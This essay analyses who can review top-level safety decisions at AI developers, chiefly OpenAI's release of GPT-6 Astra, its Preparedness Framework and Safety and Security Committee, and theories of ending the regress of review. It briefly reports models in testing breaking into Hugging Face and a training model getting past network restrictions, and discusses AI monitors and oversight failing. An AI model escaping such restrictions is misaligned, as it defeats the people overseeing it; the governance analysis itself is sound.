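# Where independent review of top-level safety decisions at AI developers ends

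## Safety decisions at the top of an AI developer and the bodies that can review them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. A few of its decisions can endanger people who have never dealt with the company. OpenAI, one such developer, cleared its model GPT-6 Astra for release on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. This section covers who could have overturned that judgment.

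OpenAI used "we" throughout the announcement and did not name the person or committee that made the decision. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns every final decision on release to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, and allows the board of directors to reverse it. The document is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. It sets High and Critical levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical.

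### Five kinds of decision

A top-level safety decision is one that nobody lower in the company can settle. The ones outsiders notice are about releasing models, and these are rarely a plain yes or no. OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small set of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It also delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," in the words of the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

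Decisions on training come earlier and get less attention. A decision to stop a training run need not reach top executives. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Restarting is harder to delegate, because someone has to judge that the danger has passed. OpenAI made that judgment on August 28, when it resumed a large run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). It had to do so again after a model in training got past network restrictions on September 20, which led to an 11-day halt, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese news site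 IT之家.

Internal use is a separate decision because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Once employees start working with a new model, they may connect it to the open internet, the company's chat system and its code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions that an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend, can block internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

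Much other review depends on a developer's decision to disclose an incident, since outsiders cannot investigate incidents they do not know about. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff detect a possible incident, investigate it, and determine whether the law requires the company to report it. Even where the law defines what is reportable, the company applies the definition first, so a regulator learns only of incidents the company has classified as reportable, unless a victim or an employee speaks up.

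The fifth kind, changing the safety framework, matters most. A reviewer who only tests compliance checks whether a company followed its rules. Whoever can rewrite those rules can permit an act they used to forbid, and the reviewer will find no violation.

OpenAI's revisions show how this can happen without bad faith. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI stopped covering the risk that models persuade or manipulate people. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that usage policies would deal with it. That may well be right, but from then on, anyone checking a release against the framework had nothing to check about persuasion. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.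 It is probably included because OpenAI wrote that document to satisfy rules it cannot edit.

The problem is sharper at the Critical level because OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending a halt in development. For a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the only guideline in the April 2025 framework is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way on August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient.

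A change to the Preparedness Framework follows the same route as a release. An internal group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. When the company makes material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it presents them to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, so the public may first learn of a change weeks after it took effect.

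### The possible reviewers

Eight sorts of body can examine decisions like these. In rough order of distance from the people who decide:

- Safety staff test models and advise on safeguards. They usually know the most, and they work for the managers they advise.
- Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own controls. They normally report to the board, which gives them some distance from the managers they check.
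- The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and oversees the company. It often hands a subject such as safety to a committee of a few directors.
- Controlling stockholders have enough votes to elect or replace the directors. They seldom look at single decisions.
- External auditors examine whether a developer's claims and controls hold, and report to someone other than the managers they examined.
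- A regulator is a public authority that enforces legal duties. Depending on the statute, it can demand documents, impose fines or order a company to stop.
- A court rules on whether somebody broke the law, and only when a party with the right to sue brings the case.
- The public, including journalists and independent researchers, judges what it can find out. It can complain, take its custom elsewhere or press for new laws.

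Older safety-critical industries deliberately keep several of these roles separate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to propose the same separation for AI developers. One named person would be responsible for each risk, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions about it, and an audit function, shielded from peer pressure, would challenge them both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. They test how the model behaves, but an external audit would also test whether the company does what it claims.

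A company's legal form affects what its directors may weigh. OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Directors of an ordinary American corporation who give up revenue for safety generally have to defend the choice as good for stockholders in the long run, while directors of a public benefit corporation can point to the purpose itself. This helps a cautious board defend its decisions but does little to correct a careless one, because under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to weigh the purpose. The people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue, and stockholders in an unlisted company need at least 2 percent of the shares between them to do so.

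### Powers and independence

A reviewer can have up to four powers, and may have some without the others: to see the evidence, to publish its findings, to block the decision, and to remove the people who made it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of company leaders that recommends on releases, sees the test results and planned safeguards for every model covered by the company's framework, but it cannot stop a release. OpenAI states in the framework that leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster." The framework also gives the group no right to publish its advice or to remove anyone.

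A body has more power to block a release if the company needs its consent than if it can only reverse the company's decision, because it can withhold consent by doing nothing. To reverse a decision, it has to notice the decision, form a view and act, perhaps after the company has announced a launch date. OpenAI's board has this weaker power under the framework, which lets it reverse a decision "where necessary." Its ability to stop a release therefore depends heavily on how early the directors hear of a decision and from whom.

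Those last points concern independence, meaning a reviewer's freedom from the party under review. The tests of independence are who appoints the reviewer, who can remove it, who pays it, and whether it gets its information from the people it is reviewing.

The Safety Advisory Group does badly on the first three. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide whether to reappoint them, and the members are leaders within the company. A member who often advised against popular launches would have some reason to worry about not being reappointed. The group has much better access to information than any outsider because it works inside the company, but reviewers close to the evidence tend to depend on the people who produce it. The board's Safety and Security Committee has the opposite problem, because the reports it can require under the framework come from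 OpenAI's leadership, which it oversees.

A company can also remove an internal check by reorganising. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the technical side of its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given the duties to other groups, but this entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and may be wrong. The other groups may do the work just as well, but a team that management can dissolve is a weak check on management.

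### Before or after, procedure or substance

A reviewer's timing matters as much as its power. A reviewer that acts before a decision can prevent harm. After the decision, a reviewer can still establish what went wrong, punish it, and make the next company more careful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* mentions one such later review, Alabama's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Most lawsuits also come after the decision.

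Later review does much to prevent harm from ordinary products, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. The case for relying on later review is weaker when nobody can undo the damage or pay for it. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy, so later review comes too late, almost by definition, for the decisions that its framework governs. If a company runs a model on its own servers, though, it can withdraw the model after release, and a reviewer who acts quickly may still limit the harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

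Earlier review also has a weakness, because the reviewer has to rely on predictions. OpenAI treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Time is also short, and each week of review adds a week of delay, at a cost the company can calculate.

A reviewer may examine the procedure behind a decision or the judgment itself, since a release can follow the procedure and still be a mistake. At OpenAI, a reviewer checking procedure would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group received the two reports the framework requires (one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards), whether it made a recommendation, and whether the chief executive or a delegate then decided.

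In its Astra announcement, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's tests for attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 percent for its predecessor. A reviewer of procedure confirms that the company ran the test and showed the result to the right people. A reviewer of substance has to judge whether the remaining 8.5 percent is tolerable, given the other safeguards that apply when the model fails to refuse. That judgment takes technical skill, access and a willingness to overrule people who know the system better. Many reviewers decline to make it. American courts, for instance, generally do not ask whether directors made a wise business decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith.

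The substance of a safety decision is easier to review when the company has committed to a numerical limit on risk. Campos and colleagues call this limit a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Once a tolerance is set, each level of dangerous capability implies a minimum strength of safeguards, and an outsider can check whether the safeguards meet it. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had set a tolerance this explicitly. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without giving a figure. A numerical tolerance would give reviewers a standard other than the company's own judgment of what is enough, but some of the dispute would shift to estimates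 of how likely an AI-assisted attack is, which rely heavily on expert opinion.

A chain of review consists of the bodies that can examine a decision and then examine one another's work. Chains differ in who makes the decision, who reviews it and with which of the four powers, who reviews the last reviewer, and what happened when events tested the arrangement. For the release of Astra, the Preparedness Framework specifies the first of these and part of the second. It allows the board to reverse the chief executive but names no one to review the board.

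## Why review cannot go on for ever, and the ways to end it

OpenAI could fill the gap above its board by creating another body to review the directors. Somebody would then have to review that body, and the gap would sit one level higher. This is the regress of review. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Nobody should trust a decision-maker that no one reviews.
2. Every reviewer is also a decision-maker.
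3. There are only finitely many reviewers.
4. Review runs one way, so no body reviews its own reviewers, even indirectly.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which people who state the problem usually leave unsaid. Given premises 3 and 4, some reviewer must come last. That reviewer is a decision-maker (premise 2) that nobody reviews, so nobody should trust it (premise 1). Its approval is therefore a poor reason to trust the body it reviewed, and the same problem applies to each body further down the chain.

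One can respond to this argument by rejecting a premise, or by accepting the conclusion and limiting the damage. Premise 3 is the hardest to reject, but critics have seriously challenged each of the other three.

### Hurwicz on guarding the guardians

Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, started from two ancient authors. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife, because nobody could trust the guards either. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Glaucon rejects premise 1, at least for guardians of the right sort, while Juvenal accepts the whole argument. Hurwicz thought the news in any daily paper was enough to show that Glaucon was wrong about the need for oversight,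 and he was interested in how far oversight can work.

He rejected a quick answer that his own field, the design of economic rules, seemed to offer. That answer is to write the rules so that obeying them is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Enforcement then looks unnecessary, because nobody gains by disobeying alone.

Hurwicz objected that this compares each player's choice only with the other choices the rules allow, which he called legal strategies. Real people also have illegal strategies. He called the game that includes both kinds the "true game", and an equilibrium of the legal game need not be an equilibrium of the true one. For example, if a manager has to report test results to a safety committee, a full and early report may be better for the manager's career than any other honest report. But leaving out a bad result may be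 better still, and the equilibrium among honest reports doesn't take that option into account.

Hurwicz defines enforcement as successful when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He considered a strict version, in which every illegal strategy is worse for every player than some legal one, but found it too demanding because a normally law-abiding player may lose by keeping the rules when everyone else is breaking them. So rules that hold in a company where most people are honest may fail in one where most are not. Rules also need what he called genuine implementation, which requires money to run the institution, information for it to work on, and legislation to authorise it. A regulator with a strong statute but no engineers would lack the information it needs.

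Hurwicz then listed ways to stop the regress. One, which he thought perhaps the least important, needs no human guardian. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of drivers who use the wrong exit, and some tribes in Washington state used to leave offenders without a boat on an island too far out for them to swim back. This avoids premise 2, because the device restrains people without anyone making a decision at the time.

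*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a parallel argument about monitors inside AI systems. A monitor that checks whether a system's processing has gone wrong relies on the same computing capacity it is checking, so it needs a second monitor, which needs a third. The paper proposes an interrupt that fires without any judgement, much as pain interrupts a person. But an automatic pause in AI training moves the decision to whoever sets the trigger and whoever can disable it.

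Hurwicz relied more on people he called "intervenors", whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage it in others. He thought such people were rare but did exist, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. Glaucon, in effect, assumed that all guardians are intervenors. Hurwicz said that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among intervenors. The weakness is that someone has to do the choosing, and nobody has shown that this person is an intervenor.

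Elections offer a way to end the chain of review without having to find good people. Suppose the police and the officials who supervise them are all corrupt. If the officials are elected, citizens can vote them out, and the police in turn guard the citizens. Premise 4 then fails because review runs in a loop. This requires free elections and a public that finds out what happened. Voters can dismiss the officials who regulate an AI company but not its directors, so the public is at least two steps from a release decision and depends on what those officials learn.

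### Self-interest as the last guard

Hurwicz also argued that a final guardian can behave well for selfish reasons. In his example, the members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. The case advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. Hurwicz inferred this motive, and he did not claim that self-interest always works this way. If the officials had been taking a share of the bribes, self-interest would have kept them quiet.

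Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had based a general solution on self-interest in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men lift cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the weight loaded how hard each of them worked, so each can ease off at the other's expense. A firm can appoint a monitor, but the monitor may ease off too. Alchian and Demsetz would give the monitor the residual, which is what remains of the team's earnings after everyone else is paid, and the right to hire and dismiss team members. A careless monitor then loses money personally, so no second monitor is needed. Alchian and Demsetz reject premise 1 because they think the right incentive can replace review.

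The solution works for cargo because the monitor bears the cost of bad monitoring, so it fails when outsiders bear that cost. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the gain. But even if a court took the whole company, the owners' expected loss would be only $100 million, and the early release would still be profitable for them. A person who collected the profit and had the last word would guard closely against waste and delay, but not nearly enough against the risk to the public.

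Another approach is to pay the monitor for monitoring. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that does this even when looking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. Faults are secretly arranged now and then, and the monitor is rewarded for reporting them. American police departments have similarly tested their officers by dropping wallets of marked money near them. A developer could slip a report with a known flaw into the papers for a release decision and see whether the safety committee notices. That would also measure how often the committee catches errors, which is otherwise a guess. But somebody still has to plant the flaws, and that person could warn the committee or make the flaws too easy to spot.

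### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's last device is a ring of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. No guard is last, so premise 4 fails and the regress never starts. However, Hurwicz's condition is that the circle succeeds if "watching" means successfully producing truthful behaviour, which assumes most of what anyone would want to prove.

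Bribery shows why the condition matters. Suppose that guard 1 steals something and guard 2 notices. If guard 2 reports the theft, guard 1 pays a fine of 50 and guard 2 receives a reward of 20, so any bribe between 20 and 50 leaves both better off than the report would. Guard 3 is supposed to report guard 2 for taking the bribe, but guard 1 watches guard 3 and will overlook a failure to do so. A reward above 50 would prevent the bribe, but it would also give guard 2 a good reason to accuse guard 1 falsely.

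Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, found that this problem is general under certain assumptions. He assumes that guardians have no ethical motives, that they value bribes as much as pay, and that any two neighbours in the chain can agree to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. The result concerns a line of guardians, but joining the ends into a circle seems unlikely to help, because each guard would gain some influence over their own watcher. By leaving out Hurwicz's intervenors, Strulovici also shows how much a chain depends on having someone honest in it, or on making private bargains hard to strike.

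The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a denser circle of guardians, in which each can check every other. In *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (2006), he objected to hierarchies of guardians because the only remedy for a corrupt guardian at the top is to add another above it. In a circle, for example, a prosecutor might check a restorative justice conference, in which an offender, a victim and others affected agree how to repair the harm. A court, the press or a human rights organisation might check the prosecutor.

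With three guards, Hurwicz's ring has three watching relationships, and guard 1 has to bribe only guard 2. If every guard watches every other, there are six relationships, and guard 1 has to win over both of the others. With five bodies, a ring has five relationships, and having every body watch every other takes twenty. This makes collusion harder, but each body then needs access to the other four and the staff to use it.

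Braithwaite cited some evidence that checks among equals work, from a survey by Declan Roche of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. Roche concluded that, in practice, participants did more to hold one another to account than the prosecutors and courts above them did. One reason was that a mother or a victim could object to a bad account while the group was still deciding. These were meetings about crimes, often among people who knew each other, a very different setting from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Braithwaite also warned that people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink, and he wanted an external check as well.

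Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, added that each body needs enough autonomy that the others cannot dominate it, and enough capacity to check them. Many of the possible reviewers of an AI developer have only one of these, and putting them in a circle does not give them the other. For example, the developer's own safety staff have the capacity but can be dismissed by their managers, while a newspaper is autonomous but cannot run the tests.

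### Ending the chain without certainty

Another option is to end review while accepting that the final reviewer will sometimes be wrong. The best-known statement of this view is by Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in *Brown v. Allen* (Jackson 1953) that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final." He observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some share of the decisions because judges see things differently, so a reversal doesn't prove that the result is more just. A "super-Supreme Court", he argued, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

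Jackson argued that further review has drawbacks, but he did not reject any of the four premises. The case concerned prisoners convicted in state courts who asked federal courts to re-examine their convictions. Federal district courts received 127 such petitions in 1941 and 541 in 1952, when only 1.8 percent of petitioners succeeded. Jackson feared that judges who had to search through so many worthless petitions would stop looking for the good ones. He would still have let a prisoner petition again with new evidence or after a change in the law, but not to raise the same question on the same evidence.

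The same case shows the harm finality can do. Two of the prisoners, aged 17 when arrested, had been sentenced to death. Their lawyers delivered the appeal papers one day late, so North Carolina's highest court declined to hear the appeal, and a majority of the Supreme Court held that this ruled out federal review too. Justice Hugo Black dissented, pointing to strong evidence that the county had kept Black citizens off its juries. Jackson voted with the majority. Yet lawyers and historians often credit the decision as a whole with widening federal review of state trials, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*.

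*The Claim of Judicial Finality in the United States* also disputes the factual basis of Jackson's line, that the Supreme Court has the last word on the constitution. It describes instead a continuing dialogue since 1789 among the branches of government, the states, scholars and the public. Both views can be right, because a court can make the final decision about a particular prisoner while the argument about the rule goes on. For most decisions that is tolerable, since a later correction helps the next person. But a later correction does not help someone the state has already executed, and it also comes too late when a safety decision has allowed irreversible harm.

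### What another reviewer adds

A fallible reviewer still catches some errors, so the regress argument is wrong to treat trust as all or nothing. How much each reviewer adds depends on whether reviewers fail separately or together. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault defeats them all. For example, a flood can disable every backup generator in a basement, even if each generator works perfectly.

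The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that a company proposes a bad decision. With probability 0.1, something misleads all the reviewers together, such as a false test result that each of them receives from management. Otherwise each reviewer independently catches the bad decision with probability 0.7. With n reviewers, the chance that it gets through is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^n

Reviewers also sometimes object to good decisions. Suppose that each reviewer objects to 5 percent of good decisions, independently of the others, and that one objection is enough to block a decision. With n reviewers, the chance of blocking a good decision is then 1 − 0.95^n.

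| Reviewers | Bad decision gets through | Good decision blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 22.6% |

The middle column never falls below 10 percent, however many reviewers the company adds. So even an endless supply of guardians, which would make premise 3 false, would not solve the problem if they all relied on the same information.

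The table also gives a rule for when another reviewer is worth having. Let b be the share of proposed decisions that are bad, L the loss when a bad one gets through, D the cost of blocking a good one, and k the cost of running the extra review. With n reviewers already in place, one more cuts the chance of a miss by 0.63 × 0.3^n and raises the chance of a wrongful block by 0.05 × 0.95^n. It is worth adding if

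b × L × 0.63 × 0.3^n > (1 − b) × D × 0.05 × 0.95^n + k

If one proposal in ten is bad and running the review uses no resources, a second reviewer is worthwhile when L is more than about 2.3 times D. A third is worthwhile above a ratio of 7, a fourth above 23 and a fifth above 72. For a catastrophe, L could be thousands of times D, so a fifth reviewer and perhaps a sixth would be worthwhile under this rule. But the fifth lowers the chance of a miss by only half a percentage point, and there are better uses for the effort.

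Suppose the company keeps four reviewers and gives one of them its own source of information, such as the right to run tests on the model directly. When management's data misleads the other three, this reviewer still has a 0.7 chance of catching the error. The chance of a miss falls to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3^4, or about 3.7 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for five reviewers who share one source. This change reduces the chance of a miss by nearly 14 times as much as adding a fifth reviewer would, and it blocks no additional good decisions. Two reviewers, one of them with independent information, would miss 11.1 percent of errors, almost as good a result as four reviewers who share one source.

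With four reviewers in place, the independent source helps more than a fifth reviewer whenever the chance of a shared fault is above about 0.8 percent, so the result does not depend much on the 10 percent figure. The size of the benefit depends on the source being truly separate. If whatever corrupts management's data also corrupts the independent tests half the time, the chance of a miss is 7.2 percent, which is still better than adding a reviewer, but by a much smaller margin.

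The calculation overstates the benefit of having many reviewers because it assumes that each stays as careful however many others there are. If four reviewers relax and each catches only half of the bad decisions, together they miss 15.6 percent, which is more than three careful reviewers would miss.

Requiring more objections for a block would reduce wrongful blocks but increase misses. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) admire the practice before a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. That rule makes sense where a delay does much less harm than an explosion would. The table uses the same rule. If a block required two objections out of four, wrongful blocks would fall from 18.5 to 1.4 percent, but misses would rise from 10.7 to 17.5 percent.

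Examples of shared faults are easy to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board or regulator relying on the engineers' account would have missed that significance too.

Several checks can also fail together because the overseers don't understand what they are overseeing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares central banks with a hypothetical AI system that governs and is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank has to meet a public inflation target and testify to the legislature, and its leaders can be replaced. All three checks work only if the legislature can judge monetary policy. The paper argues that such checks would become "correlated failures" if nobody could evaluate the AI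 system. Sending the overseers more data would not fix this, since they could not interpret it.

### Limiting what the last reviewer can do

Whichever body has the last word will sometimes be wrong, so the remaining option is to limit the harm from its mistakes. Institutional designs often neglect this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents oversee one another under a final board of people from the foundation behind the project. The paper acknowledges that it specifies no term limits, rotation or outside accountability for that board.

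Approvals can expire. A permanent approval stands until somebody notices a problem and persuades the reviewer to reopen the case. An approval that lapses after, say, six months forces a new decision even if nobody complains, and by then there may be evidence from actual use. This works only if the activity has to stop when nobody renews the approval. Renewals can also become a formality, especially if the reviewer sees the same management summary each time. Jackson's objection to hearing the same question on the same evidence applies here, so a renewal should require new tests or a report on incidents since the last approval.

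Taking reversible steps reduces the loss, L, but not the chance of error. A company can release a model to a few hundred customers before a few million, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a mistaken release to 1 percent of them does 1 percent of the damage of a full release. Some harm does not grow that way, because a single customer may be able to misuse a model for a serious attack.

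Stop rules fixed in advance take some decisions away from the final reviewer when the pressure is greatest. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall past a set level, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote this rule in calm conditions. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance which test result would stop training. The rule binds the final reviewer only if that reviewer cannot change it once that result comes in, so changes should need another body's consent or take effect after a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the stop to have been used or tested under independent observation, and they prefer an admission that this has never happened to a description of a process.

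Publishing the reasons for a decision helps outsiders find mistakes, even if they cannot reverse them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose writing a record before anyone acts on the decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether it is still possible to stop and undo the decision. What happened next would be added later. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary that leaves out the challengers' names to protect junior staff. The contents of a record could be kept secret, but not the fact that it exists.

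They would judge the decision-maker on whether the evidence was disclosed and warnings were answered in writing, not just on the outcome. Judging by outcomes alone teaches people to avoid risk in the wrong way, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They also concede that a record is useless if it cannot lead to any consequence.

Finally, appeals can go to a different body from the one that made the decision, because people are often reluctant to find mistakes in their own work. The second body's decision is final, so the chain still ends. The calculation above suggests choosing this body more for its separate information than for its seniority.

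Who may appeal matters just as much. A company whose release is blocked knows about the decision, has lawyers, and has a lot of money at stake. The people a wrongful approval would endanger may not know about the decision at all. If only the company can appeal, the appeals body will correct some wrongful blocks but never review a wrongful approval.

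## OpenAI: a nonprofit safety committee watched by two attorneys general

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The nonprofit controlled the whole company, and investors in the for-profit arm had no vote in choosing its directors. Four of the six directors made the decision without the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody had formal authority to review the decision. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

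The pressure came from employees and Microsoft, neither of which had a say under the bylaws. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a board seat, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees also stood to lose money, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a walkout would probably have ended the sale. The directors could lawfully have refused to give way, but they would then have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody left to work on them.

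The Supreme Court can be final in Justice Jackson's sense because the losing side has no other court to go to, but OpenAI's staff had another employer to go to by Monday. The board had final legal authority, but it needed several hundred people to keep working under its decision, and they could refuse. This amounted to a sort of review, but a poor one, because the staff had seen hardly any of the evidence, since the board had published only a few sentences, and many of them had a financial interest in the result. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman also lost their seats as a result, and only Adam D'Angelo is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

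The episode was not a clear test of a safety veto. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors dismissed him partly because they could not do their job as reviewers.

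The power to dismiss a chief executive was hard to use because it put everybody's job and shares at risk. OpenAI's present arrangement relies mainly on the power to hold back one model for a few weeks, which puts much less at risk.

### From the advisory group to the nonprofit's board

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first it only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it, according to OpenAI (2024), so he was helping to oversee himself. In September 2024 the board removed Altman from the committee, appointed Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and set out the committee's powers in a written resolution.

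OpenAI took its current form in an October 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It controls the PBC through special Class N shares, which carry the right to choose the PBC's directors.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities, and OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out California's terms. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

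The chain still starts with the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, as in the Preparedness Framework. Next comes the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety and security practices in both the development and deployment of models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This partly addresses the worry that a company can loosen its own rules, because the committee can refuse a model that complies with them.

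Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation and the PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The Preparedness Framework describes only a weaker power, to reverse decisions. The two documents are consistent if the chief executive's decision takes effect only once the committee agrees. OpenAI has not published the contract, and the memorandum defines the approval right by "current practice" before the restructuring, which is not public either.

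The Foundation's full board sits above the committee. It has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so others may be able to remove directors as well. A board can normally change or abolish its own committees. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not require his consent.

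| Body | What it can see | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Test results and planned safeguards | Advise |
| Chief executive or delegate | Everything in the company | Approve or refuse |
| SSC | Management's reports; its chair also receives what the PBC's board receives | Halt it or require safeguards |
| Foundation's board | What the SSC and management report | Reverse it; replace the PBC's directors |
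| Attorneys general | Meetings, notices of corporate changes, documents they subpoena | Ask a court to act |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties | Order the company to stop, if it has broken the law |

Nothing OpenAI has published gives the SSC a right to publish its own findings. If the committee refused a release and the full board overrode it, the public might learn of this only through a resignation or a leak.

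### What the attorneys general can enforce

Few people can take a charity's directors to court, so the law relies on public officials to do it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity." The attorney general's role partly makes up for a limit in public benefit corporation law, which allows only stockholders to sue to enforce the public purpose.

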